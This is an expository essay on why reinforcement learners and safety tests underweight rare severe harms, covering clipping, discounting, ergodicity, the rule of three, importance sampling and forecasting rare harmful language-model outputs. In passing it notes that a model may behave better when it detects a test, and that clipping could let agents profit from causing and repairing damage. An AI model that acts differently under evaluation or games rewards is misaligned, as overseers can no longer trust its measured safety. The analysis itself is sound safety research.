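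In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) train a four-legged robot in simulation. They keep safe and unsafe experience in separate buffers because falls become rare as the robot improves, and a safety predictor trained on a mixed buffer could forget them. The predictor corrects the robot's actions directly, so its estimate of danger stays separate from the reward until the robot acts.

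Designers must also choose how long to keep old failures. *Self-ReSET* (2026), a safety training method for language models, stores the beginnings of unsafe reasoning in a separate buffer and discards the oldest when the buffer is full, to keep the examples relevant to the current model. Only new failures push out old ones, so a long safe period doesn't empty the buffer, but a burst of one kind of failure could still displace another kind. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) found a similar trade-off in Q-learning, where larger buffers reduced forgetting up to a point, after which outdated experience began to interfere.

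### Clipping large penalties

Reward clipping can also greatly shrink a harm before the learner stores it. Designers often replace rewards above 1 with 1 and those below −1 with −1, so that the same training settings work across problems with very different scores. In the running example, clipping turns a harm of L = 500 or L = 2,000 into a harm of 1. The risky action then has a mean of 0.998 in both versions, so the learner can't tell them apart. It still picks the action with the higher true mean when L = 500, though it greatly overstates the advantage, but it picks the wrong action when L = 2,000. Any lower limit on the reward between −799 and 0 leads to the same mistake, because the clipped harm is too small to pull the risky action's mean below 0.2.

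Clipping can also give small penalties too much weight. *Go-Explore* (2019) describes the Atari game Pitfall, where common penalties can be as small as 1 point and rare rewards are worth 2,000 to 5,000. With both clipped to a magnitude of 1, avoiding penalties mattered so much that learning became nearly impossible. *Go-Explore* instead multiplied every reward by 0.001, which preserves the proportions. In the running example with L = 2,000, this would give the risky action a mean of about −0.001 and the safe action 0.0002, so the safe action would still correctly rank higher. But everyday differences become tiny, and a network may learn them slowly.

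Clipping may even reward a learner for causing damage and repairing it. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives language-model agents credit for completing steps that depend on one another and takes credit away when they undo one. With a clipping limit of 0.3, an agent loses only 0.3 for undoing the first of three linked steps. It then earns credit for the repair in several amounts too small to be clipped, and ends up 0.3 ahead. The researchers didn't see agents exploit this, and turns in which agents lost credit were rare in their data. But in one of their tests, the version without effective clipping performed best.

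### Discounting harms that come later

Discounting shrinks a harm more the longer it is delayed. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, a harm that arrives 100 steps later keeps 0.95^100 of its weight, or about 0.6%, so a harm of 500 counts as about 3. The table shows the results when the risky action gives its usual reward immediately but any harm arrives 100 steps later. The safe action is worth 0.2 throughout.

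| Discount factor | A cost of 500 counts as | Value of the risky action when L = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3 | 0.987 |
| 0.99 | 183 | 0.267 |
| 0.995 | 303 | −0.213 |
| 0.999 | 452 | −0.811 |

Even at a discount factor of 0.99, a common setting, the learner prefers the risky action. This is not a mistake if the designer chose that factor because they care less about later harm. But designers often choose it for convenience, and *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) calls discounting "a kind of mathematical hack". It proves that a policy can be optimal under discounting and still have an infinite total cost. For example, at a discount factor of 0.95, a cost of 1 on every step forever has a discounted total of 20, so a learner would choose it over a single immediate cost of 25 with no costs afterwards.

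*ProCredit* (2026) found that language-model agents trained with discounting took fewer turns and lost accuracy on medium and hard tasks, since each extra turn makes the final reward worth less. Discounting also makes a later harm count for less, so an agent benefits from postponing a harm even when the delay does nothing to prevent it.

A designer can raise the penalty to compensate for discounting. Hu and colleagues calculate how large a collision penalty must be to make every trajectory that ends in a collision score worse than any safe one, provided the collision comes within H steps of the first unsafe move. Their formula divides by the discount factor raised to the power H, which cancels the discount. For rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.95 and no fear term, the penalty has to be about 13 when H is 10 and about 3,360 when H is 100. Clipping would undo this correction.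 Intrinsic fear with a short radius doesn't solve the problem either, because a radius of five marks only the last five states before the harm and so doesn't mark an action taken 100 steps earlier.

Some safety methods raise a penalty when harm arrives and let it decay when none follows, so a delayed harm can also return after the penalty has faded. Hiremath (2026), in *Regret-Aware Policy Optimization*, simulated content spreading through networks where the signal of harm arrived 50 steps late. Hiremath introduced an item, removed it for 200 steps and then introduced it again. In 250-node networks, the second peak was 1.08 times the first for a policy trained only on reward and 1.01 times for one trained on the delayed costs. Hiremath's method has the platform keep a lasting record of where harm occurred and steer content away from those places. This cut the ratio to 0.33 and kept 82% of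 the reward. Switching off the steering for the second introduction raised the ratio to 0.91.

The high ratios are weaker evidence than they look. Hiremath froze each policy and cleared its memory between the two introductions, so without the steering it was bound to behave the same way both times. The ratio also compares each method only with itself, so a policy that kept the spread small both times would score 1 too. The experiment shows that a lasting record can block a repeat of a delayed harm, but not how often learners trained with fading penalties would cause one.

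## When the average is correct and still misleads

Suppose a learner has none of the faults described so far. It knows the true rate of the harm, forgets nothing, and receives every penalty in full and without delay. With L = 500, it still takes the risky action because 0.499 is more than 0.2. Whether this is the right choice depends on how the designer chose 500 and what the average combines.

### The break-even rule

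Write g for the usual gain from the risky action, s for the safe action's reward, L for the cost of the harm and p for its probability. The risky action's mean is (1 − p)g − pL, which is larger than s when

p < (g − s)/(g + L)

With g = 1 and s = 0.2, the break-even probability is 0.0016 for L = 500 and 0.0004 for L = 2,000. The true probability of 0.001 lies between them, so the choice depends on which value of L is used. A learner can estimate p by counting, given enough tries, but it can't check L this way because it only receives the number the designer wrote down.

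Underestimating the harm is the worse mistake here. If the harm is really a loss of 2,000 and the designer enters 500, the learner takes the risky action and does 1.201 worse per round than it would with the safe one. If the loss is really 500 and the designer enters 2,000, the learner takes the safe action and does only 0.299 worse per round than it would with the risky one. An unsure designer should therefore enter the mean of the plausible losses, not the most likely one. If the designer gives 500 an 80% chance and 2,000 a 20% chance, the mean is 800, which is just enough to make the safe action better.

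In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) applied the same rule to published reward functions for self-driving cars. They treated staying parked as the safe action, a completed trip as the gain and a crash halfway as the harm, and asked what crash rate would make driving and parking equally good. They could calculate this rate for nine papers. In seven, a drive that crashed halfway scored higher than staying parked, so the reward function favored driving even if a crash was certain. Even the strictest of the nine would still have favored driving over parking for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimated for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. All eight research teams that explained how they chose their rewards had adjusted them by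 trial and error until the learner behaved acceptably.

A low crash penalty can help an agent that is still learning to drive. If it receives the full penalty for every crash, it may learn, correctly, that at its current skill it is better off not driving, and then never improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving gets better, but someone still has to know the true value. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that the simplest safety reward was still a collision penalty set by hand, though some designs made it grow with the car's speed at impact. None of the safety standards it examined defined safety in a way that a reward designer could use. The penalty formula of Hu and colleagues only ranks collisions below safe trajectories, so it doesn't determine how unlikely a collision must be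 for a trip to be worth making.

### Contexts the learner can't see

A harm with an overall probability of 0.001 may not be equally likely in every round. Suppose it occurs only on icy roads, which make up 1% of rounds, and has a probability of 0.1 there. The overall rate is still 0.001. With L = 500, a learner that can't detect ice takes the risky action every time and earns an average of 0.499 per round. A learner that can detect ice takes the safe action there and the risky one elsewhere, so it never causes the harm and earns an average of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.992.

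The figure of 0.499 is a correct average over all rounds, but the risky action is worth 1 on a dry road and −49.1 on ice, so the average matches neither. Pooling dry and icy rounds also does damage when L = 2,000, but of a different kind. The learner that can't see the ice now plays safe everywhere and earns 0.2, while the one that can see it still earns 0.992.

With more actions to choose from, pooling can lead to a choice that is wrong in every context. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* with a delivery robot that might work in either a small town or a big city. Suppose, for illustration, that one route earns 10 in the town and −20 in the city, another earns −20 in the town and 10 in the city, and a third earns 3 in both. If the two places are equally likely, the third route has the best average, but a robot that knew where it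 was would never use it.

Separating the contexts doesn't make the harm easier to find. A thousand rounds include about ten on ice, and the chance that ten risky choices there all go well is 35%, close to the 37% chance of no harm in a thousand pooled tries. But separation does make the learner less likely to forget a harm after it happens. With a learning rate of 0.1 and L = 500, the learner needs 40 tries without another harm before it ranks the risky action first again. The chance of 40 such tries in a row is 1.5% on ice, compared with 96% when the learner pools all rounds.

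Dividing the data helps only if something observable distinguishes the dangerous rounds from the others. If the harm occurs at random, the learner has to decide whether to accept the risk.

### Good averages that harm individuals

The gains and losses may also go to different people. If a thousand people each take the risky action once with L = 500 and one of them suffers the harm, the total is 499, compared with 200 for the safe action. If they share the results equally, everyone gets 0.499 instead of 0.2. If they don't, or if the harm is an injury that nobody can share, 999 people are each 0.8 better off than with the safe action, and one is 500.2 worse off.

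Several statistical papers from 2026 propose ways to limit such harm. Li, Wu and Shi, in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with four patients who receive either surgery or medication at each of two stages. Surgery at both stages has the best total outcome, 30, but in half the cases the patient would have done better on medication. Surgery followed by medication totals 29 and lowers this harm rate from half to a quarter. Their method penalizes the harm rate, and the penalty's weight, β, sets how much the designer will give up in total outcome to avoid harm.

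They tested it on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients. The policy that ignored harm had an average outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 27%. With β = 5, the average outcome fell by 16% to 5.11, and the harm rate fell to 8%. These harm rates are estimates that depend on an assumed correlation between each patient's two possible outcomes, which can't be measured because nobody observes how the same patient would have fared on both treatments. Under other assumed correlations, the harm rate with β = 5 was about 11%. The paper reports 27% for the policy that ignored harm under every assumption, although its formula depends on the correlation, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

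Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, discuss a much-debated example in which a treatment cuts the death rate by 28 percentage points in both women and men. It saves 28% of the women and harms none of them, but it saves 49% of the men and kills 21% who would have lived without it. Everyone agrees on treating the women. One can defend treating the men too, because a man who doesn't know how the treatment would affect him improves his chance of survival by 28 points if he takes it. That defence is much weaker when the person who chooses the risk isn't the one who bears it.

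Scauda and colleagues leave the question open for an individual man and instead maximise the average outcome subject to a cap on worst-case harm. They show that the best policy often ranks groups by expected gain divided by worst-case harm. In one of their examples, a new treatment raises the share of good outcomes from 15% to 65% in one group and from 55% to 95% in another. The first group has the larger average gain, but up to 15% of its members could be people who would do well without the new treatment and badly with it. In the second group this share can't exceed 5%, because only 5% do badly on the new treatment. The ratios are 0.50/0.15 = 3.3 and 0.40/0.05 = 8, so the second group gets the treatment first despite its smaller average gain.

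A treatment policy can guarantee a limit on the probability of harm without knowing who would be harmed. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) describes an intervention that helps 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount. A learner that maximises the average would give it to everyone. Jin and Egami's method instead tests, for each new person, the hypothesis that the treatment would do harm, and treats only if the evidence against that hypothesis is strong enough. With data from a randomised experiment, this keeps the probability of harming a new person below a chosen limit, whatever the distribution of outcomes. They applied the method to an AI-powered intervention meant to weaken belief in conspiracy theories.

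Caps of this kind limit how many people are harmed, regardless of how badly, so they are better suited to common, moderate harms than to rare, severe ones. In the running example, the risky action turns out worse than the safe one with probability 0.001 whether L is 500 or 2,000, so a 1% cap would allow it in both cases. For outcomes of different sizes, Scauda and colleagues instead cap the expected loss, which is 0.5 per person when L = 500 and 2 when L = 2,000.

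### Losses that compound

When rewards add up across rounds, a single actor that repeats a bet many times avoids the problem of distribution, since the same actor collects the gains and bears the harms. Over a million rounds with L = 500, nearly every learner earns close to 0.499 per round. This no longer holds when each loss reduces what the actor can stake next.

Take a bet that increases a player's wealth by 5% with probability 0.98 and otherwise destroys 95% of it. Mean wealth grows by 3% a round, since 0.98 × 1.05 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 1.03. For a player who stakes everything each time, what matters over many rounds is the average of the logarithm, because wealth multiplies:

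0.98 × ln 1.05 + 0.02 × ln 0.05 ≈ −0.012

So a typical player's wealth shrinks by about 1.2% a round. The table shows the results for players who start with 1.

| Rounds | Mean wealth | Median wealth | Players who are ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.34 | 1.63 | 82% |
| 100 | 19.2 | 0.30 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 trillion | 0.000006 | 22% |

After 100 rounds, the 13% of players who have never lost hold 91% of all the wealth. The mean is correct, but only someone who owned a share in every player's fortune would receive it. After ten rounds, though, the bet looks even better to most players than it is on average, because they haven't lost yet.

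If the player instead bets only 63% of their wealth each round, that wealth grows by about 1.2% a round in the long run, the highest rate this bet allows. The rule for choosing this stake is called the Kelly criterion, after John Kelly, who published it in 1956.

The physicist Ole Peters bases a broad criticism of economics on this difference. *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (Peters, 2019) uses a coin toss that adds 50% to a player's wealth or takes away 40%. The mean grows by 5% a round, while a typical player loses about 5%. A quantity is ergodic if its average over time for one player equals its average across many players at one moment. Wealth in this game isn't ergodic. Peters argues that averaging over possible outcomes makes sense only for a group that pools its winnings, and that an individual should maximise the growth rate of their own wealth over time.

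### The economists' replies

Economists' standard account of choice under risk, expected utility theory, had long offered an answer to such bets. It holds that people maximise the average of some function of their wealth, not of wealth itself. If that function is the logarithm, they turn down both Peters's coin toss and the 5% bet. Peters accepts that the mathematics matches his own, but says he derives the logarithm from how wealth grows, while economists attribute it to a person's psychology.

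Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility makes no assumption about ergodicity. It can rank gambles that someone faces only once, and the ranking makes sense even if nobody receives the average. They also give a case where maximising growth fails. A person with $10,000 must choose between two processes that run for three rounds. The first divides their wealth by 1,000 every round. The second normally multiplies it by 10, but each round has a one in 10,000 chance of dividing it by 10 to the power of 200,000 instead. The first process has the higher average growth rate, but it is certain to leave the person with almost nothing. The second gives them $10 million with a probability above 99.9%, and nearly everyone would choose it. So although a plain average can give a rare disaster too little weight, a growth-rate rule can give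 it too much.

Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares ergodicity economics with expected utility theory on a standard investment problem. Ergodicity economics, which maximises growth, recommends putting a share of wealth in a risky asset equal to its excess return divided by its variance. Expected utility theory also divides this share by a measure of the investor's risk aversion. The two agree when that measure is 1, so growth maximisation is a special case of expected utility theory. Toda adds that ergodicity economics has little to offer once a person also earns and spends money along the way.

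Peters relies on a Copenhagen experiment in which people made 312 choices between gambles that added or subtracted fixed sums, and 312 between gambles that multiplied their wealth. Everyone acted more cautiously in the multiplying version, as his theory predicts and a fixed utility function doesn't. Doctor and colleagues object that only ten randomly chosen rounds out of each 312 counted towards the payment, and that multiplying gambles are harder to assess, which itself makes people cautious. Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, called Peters's programme traditional growth optimisation with a new justification. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023), with Peters among them, answered that its predictions differ from those of expected utility and that experiments support them.

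The dispute about human psychology matters little for machine learning, because both sides agree that a player who maximises mean wealth in the coin toss will almost surely go broke.

### Compounding rewards in reinforcement learning

A standard learner maximises an expected sum, so it can make the same mistake. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023) trained PPO on Peters's coin toss and let it choose what fraction of its wealth to stake. The resulting policies were less risky than staking everything, but they still lost money over time. To fix this, the paper estimates from data how the size of the rewards depends on the total so far, and uses the estimate to find a transformation, similar to a logarithm, that evens out the rewards. When PPO trained on changes in the transformed total, it learned to make money over time.

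Later work estimates growth directly. *Beyond expected value* (2025), a paper on geometric means, combines the usual objective with a growth rate calculated from the latest rewards along a single run. Baumann and colleagues describe another approach, which repeats the same bet several times within each training episode so that the learner is exposed to compounding. Switching to the average reward per step, a common alternative objective, doesn't help, because the learner still averages across possible runs before taking growth into account. Baumann and colleagues note that researchers have tried all three remedies only on fairly simple problems. The learned transformation also needs a record of how the total changes over a run, and in a more complex task it may have to differ between situations.

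### Whether a correct price is enough

The main objection to all these cases is that expected value is enough once the designer assigns the right reward to every outcome. In the 5% bet, a designer can use the change in log wealth as the reward. The mean reward then becomes −0.012, so an ordinary learner does not stake everything. In the HIV study, β sets the penalty for harm. Hidden contexts require better information rather than a different objective. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the general argument in the 1940s by proving that anyone whose choices satisfy a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expectation of some utility function.

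Expected value can account for irreversible harm if the learner looks far enough ahead. Baumann and colleagues describe a delivery robot with two routes. The direct route earns 90 points a trip but carries a 1% chance of destroying the robot, and the safe route earns 80. The direct route averages 89 points per trip, yet a robot that keeps using it will eventually be destroyed and lose all its future deliveries. The single-trip average misleads because it leaves out that loss. On the direct route, the expected total before destruction is 8,910 points, however long the robot could have worked. Over 23 or more trips, the safe route has the higher expected total, so a robot that maximises that total will choose it. But with a discount factor below about 0.92 per trip, the robot picks the direct route.

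Harms missing from the reward function are a more serious problem. Knox and colleagues warn that outcomes left out of a reward function have no effect on the reward. For example, a driving reward that measures progress but not passenger comfort does not penalize violent braking. Designers should include such harms, but they can include only the ones they foresee. Rare harms are the easiest to leave out, because testing may never produce them.

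Some people also deny that a finite penalty can represent certain harms, because any finite L gives a break-even probability above zero. Even with L at a billion, the learner will take the risky action for an extra 0.8 if the chance of harm is below about eight in ten billion. Someone who thinks that no number of small conveniences can justify a death rejects von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition, which requires such a probability to exist. Making L infinite doesn't capture this view well, because the learner would rate a one-in-a-thousand chance of death exactly as bad as one in a billion. Since nearly every action carries some risk, it could hardly choose between actions. People who drive to a restaurant accept a small risk of killing someone for a minor benefit, which suggests that most of them don't treat a death as infinitely bad.

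Curved utility functions raise a related problem when the stakes are lives rather than money. A commenter on *exploring ergodicity in the context of longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that ergodicity economics isn't needed because a risk-averse utility function already rejects repeated ruinous bets. The commenter adds that such a function, applied to lives, gives each further life saved less value, which some utilitarians find unappealing.

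A designer who can't decide how heavily to penalise harm might instead limit its probability and maximise the average within that limit. Li and colleagues show that a policy trained with a given penalty β is also the best policy under some limit on harm. Choosing that limit therefore implies a penalty, even if nobody states it. In practice, the choice between a limit and a penalty can depend on which number people can judge more reliably. A regulator may find it easier to defend a maximum crash rate than a cost per crash, and can check the rate against records of human driving. Other objectives, such as conditional value at risk and exponential utility, give the worst outcomes more weight than a plain average does, and the designer has to choose how much more.

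## Finding harms that ordinary sampling misses

A designer can give a harm more weight in the objective, but a learner can apply that weight only to harms it has encountered or been told about. If an action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing harm each time, more than a third of learners that try it a thousand times will never encounter the harm, and their records of it will look the same as records of a harmless action.

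Tests of finished systems have the same weakness. A system that fails once in a million uses is a thousand times safer than one that fails once in 1,000, but their success rates, 99.9999% and 99.9%, differ by only about a tenth of a percentage point. AdvBench, a common benchmark of harmful requests to language models, has 520 prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that the system that fails once in 1,000 uses would have a 59% chance of a perfect score on a test of that size.

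Averages also hide which prompts cause failures. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) gave each prompt to each model three times and found no failures in 81.7% of the prompt-model pairs. A few prompts produced most of the failures, some of them on all three attempts, so hardly any individual prompt had a failure rate close to the 14.4% average.

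### The rule of three

Suppose a system has not failed in any of n independent trials. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean trials is about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. A clean run on 520 prompts puts the failure rate below about 0.57%, or one in 174. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million, a tester needs about three million clean trials. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial experienced. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

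In the running example, the number of clean tries a learner needs depends on the break-even probability. To be 95% confident that the risky action is better on average, the learner would need about 1,900 clean tries with L = 500 and about 7,500 with L = 2,000.

Safe systems can easily fail this test. A system with a true failure rate of one in a million gets through three million trials without a failure only 5% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, it needs a true rate of about one in 58 million. Even a system that passes can have a rate just under one in a million, which would lead to nearly 1,000 failures in a billion uses.

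Kaur's argument is more favourable to benchmarks. Suppose someone is unsure whether a system fails on 1% or 0.5% of prompts. Seeing no failures on 520 prompts is strong evidence for the lower rate, cutting the odds of the higher one by a factor of about 14. If the rates are instead 0.01% and 0.005%, the same result cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.03. Benchmarks of this size are therefore useful for common harms but provide almost no evidence about how often rare ones occur.

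### Assumptions that fail in deployment

The bound of 3/n holds only if the trials are independent, and test prompts often aren't. Many are variants of one template, and a model tends to treat them alike. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between responses to them. With 25 variants and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts count as only about 153 independent ones. Kaur adds that if a human tester sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, they count as one trial.

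The test inputs must also resemble those in deployment. If a harm occurs only on inputs that the test almost never includes, finding no harm in the test does not show that it will be rare in deployment. Kaur compared two benchmarks to 9,089 real user queries and found that benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks could still resemble real attacks.

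Testers can also miss failures that do occur. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of zero events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If the checks catch only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

Failure rates can also change after testing. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) warns that estimates for harmful actions rely on sparse, changing data, partly because attackers work to make past estimates obsolete. A model may also behave better when it detects a test than it would in use.

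Tests usually look at single attempts, but deployment often involves a series of linked ones. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four milestones. A developer starts an AI agent at each milestone ten times, and the agent fails every time. The developer wants 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task in deployment. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the test results support this claim for at least 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, they support it for only ten.

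Both figures assume that the agent's chance of passing a milestone is never higher in deployment than in the test, whatever has happened before. The test can't verify this assumption. Suppose the agent passes both milestones of a two-part task when a hidden condition is present, which happens in 1% of deployments, and passes neither otherwise. Each milestone then has a 1% pass rate on its own. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.01% chance of passing both, but the real chance is 1%.

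### Importance sampling

A designer with a simulator can make the harm common and then correct for the change. In the running example with L = 2,000, the true probability of the harm is p = 0.001, and the designer sets its probability in the simulator to q = 0.5.

Half of the simulated tries now bring the harm, so a plain average of the rewards would be about −999.5. To correct this, the designer multiplies each reward by the true probability of its outcome divided by the simulated probability. For the harm, this weight is p/q = 0.002, which turns −2,000 into −4. For the ordinary outcome, it is (1 − p)/(1 − q) = 1.998, which turns 1 into 1.998. The expected value of the weighted rewards is

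0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × 1.998 = −1.001

This is the true mean of the risky action, and the estimate is much less noisy. The reward from a single ordinary try has a variance of p(1 − p)(L + 1)², or about 4,000. The weighted reward is always either −4 or 1.998, so its variance is about 9.

| Harm's probability in the simulator | Weight on a harm | Weight on an ordinary reward | Variance of one try |
|---|---|---|---|
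| 0.001 (true value) | 1 | 1 | 4,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.009 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 1.998 | 9.0 |
| 0.667 | 0.0015 | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 999 | 1,001 |

Plain sampling needs about 277,000 tries to get the standard error down to 0.12, a tenth of the gap between the two actions, while importance sampling with q = 0.5 needs about 620. The variance rises again when q is close to 1, because the ordinary reward is then rarely sampled and has a very large weight when it is.

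Without the weights, oversampling with L = 500 and q = 0.5 would give an average of −249.5, and the learner would reject an action that is better on average. The weights also depend on knowing p. With L = 2,000, a designer who wrongly believes that p is 0.0001 gets an estimate of 0.80 from the simulator, and the risky action looks better than the safe one. Importance sampling can't correct that belief. It is most useful when the designer knows how often something goes wrong but needs a simulation to find out what happens next.

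*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) covers how to estimate the probability of rare failures in safety tests. If a failure has a probability of one in a billion, plain sampling needs about 100 billion runs to estimate that probability with a relative error of 10%. Importance sampling can reduce this number by making failures more common in the simulator, then weighting each run to correct for the change. But this becomes harder when a run has many steps, because the weights for each step multiply. If the simulator raises the chance of harm from 0.001 to 0.5 at each of 20 steps, a run without any harm has a weight of about a million.

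Corso and colleagues train a second policy to steer the simulator towards failures. Training starts by counting the worst few runs as failures, then tightens the definition as the policy improves. On a pendulum-balancing task, this method gave more accurate estimates than plain sampling and needed fewer runs. Such a search may find only one type of failure, so they train several steering policies and combine their samples.

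Weighting the samples cannot account for a harm that the simulator never produces. If the designer has left out black ice, the estimate will be precise but wrong. Running the search on a real system avoids this problem but requires causing the failures on purpose.

### Rare events the learner doesn't cause

Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, built importance sampling into a learner for events that occur regardless of its actions, such as a gust of wind that rolls a robot over or a broken link in a computer network. At each step, a rare event occurs with a small probability ε, which can differ between situations. When it does, the next situation comes from a distribution g that doesn't depend on the learner's action. Otherwise, the next situation comes from the ordinary dynamics f, which do depend on the action.

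The learner can't prevent the event, but its earlier choices may limit the damage, for example by adding spare links to a network. The running example doesn't fit this model directly, because the learner's action in that example determines whether the harm can occur. It would fit if the risky action put the learner in an exposed position, where an accident happened with probability 0.001 whatever the learner did next.

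The designer has to know ε and be able to change it in the simulator, but doesn't need to know f or g. The algorithm estimates the value of a fixed policy. It starts by making rare events happen in half of all steps. After each step, it weights the reward plus the discounted value of the next situation, as in the example above, and moves its estimate towards the result. It also keeps a running estimate T of how much rare events contribute to the value and another, U, of how much ordinary steps contribute. It then sets the simulated probability of a rare event to

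|T| / (|T| + |U|)

within limits that keep both outcomes possible. In the running example, T would approach −2 and U would approach 0.999, so the simulated probability would settle at 0.667, which has the lowest variance in the table.

Frank and colleagues prove that when the learner stores its values in a table, its estimates converge to the true values with probability 1, as long as the system's long-run behaviour doesn't depend on where it starts. They also prove that a learner estimating values as a weighted sum of features converges to the same answer as ordinary temporal-difference learning, which updates a value using the estimated value of the next situation. The proofs don't extend to neural networks or to policies that change during learning.

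They first tested the algorithm on small random problems with a rare event of probability 0.001. The event was a large gain, averaging 10,000, because one of the comparison methods required positive rewards. The algorithm beat ordinary temporal-difference learning, even though they gave that method 2,300 times as many steps of experience. The algorithm also nearly matched a method that needs full knowledge and control of the simulator's probabilities.

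The second test was a simulated telecommunications network linking ten cities, with heavy penalties for undelivered traffic. Each link failed about once in four years. Frank and colleagues reported a daily chance of at least one failure of 0.00896, although nine links with that failure rate give about 0.006. The algorithm raised the chance to 0.155, equivalent to each link failing every 54 days. Its estimate settled quickly, while ordinary temporal-difference learning took much longer to reach the same value. The test used a fixed policy that built a network with no spare links, so it shows that the algorithm can evaluate a policy faster, but not that it can find a safer one.

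### Rare harms that build up through common steps

Some disasters are rare only because many fairly common things have to go wrong in a row. Suppose a disaster requires ten consecutive slips, each with a probability of 0.1, and any recovery ends the run safely. The probability of disaster is one in ten billion. Direct averaging, which counts complete disasters, would need about a trillion runs to estimate this with a relative error of 10%. If the learner can start at any of the ten stages, it can try each one 10,000 times and multiply the ten estimated probabilities, which gives about the same accuracy in 100,000 steps.

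Cheng and Weare (2024), in *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, prove a general result of this kind for least-squares temporal-difference learning. This method uses a batch of data to estimate how often each situation leads to each other one, then solves for all the values together. For a problem with n situations, the data it needs for a given relative accuracy grows no faster than n³, whereas the data needed for direct averaging can grow exponentially with n.

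The proof assumes that the data include starts from every situation reasonably often. It also assumes that a path of fairly likely steps connects the situations and that long jumps are very unlikely. When Cheng and Weare chose starting situations according to how often the system naturally visits them, the errors grew exponentially, and with 80 situations the method usually gave no answer. Predicting rare crashes this way therefore requires data that start close to a crash.

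This method doesn't help in the running example, because the harm arrives in a single jump with no stages in between. The learner still has to count harms to estimate the probability of that jump. The proof also doesn't cover online methods, which update after every step, like the learners in the running example. Cheng and Weare expect online methods to converge very slowly when the event takes a long time to occur.

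### Forecasting from near-failures

A tester who can't safely cause failures can instead measure how close the system comes to failing and extrapolate using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict harmful answers. A model that refuses a request once may still have a small chance p of complying on another attempt. The researchers estimated p for each test query, by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of a specific harmful one, and converted it into a score, −ln(−ln p). They assumed that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly as that score rises. They fitted this line to the ten highest scores and extended it to rarer queries.

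With such a line, −ln p for the riskiest query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The factor is then 1.5, and extending the line gives a chance of about 0.2% for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000, although the tester may never have seen a harmful answer.

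Jones and colleagues tested this on two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

The method depends on near-failures, and the running example has none, so there is no trend to extend. A forecast can also be too low if deployment includes a rare kind of query that the test set lacks.

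Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found errors of this sort on real prompts. They took toxic prompts from a collection of user conversations and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven models they tested. They show that part of the error is noise that differs between models only in scale. The rest depends on how the model's risk scores are distributed. If scores on common inputs are unrelated to scores on a rare kind, no forecast based only on the common inputs can predict the scores on the rare ones.

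Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model to make the forecast more accurate. At each step, they randomly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They use the test set to forecast the highest risk scores in the deployment, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. A model could also reduce the error by becoming riskier, so their main method discards the part of any adjustment that pushes a risk score up.

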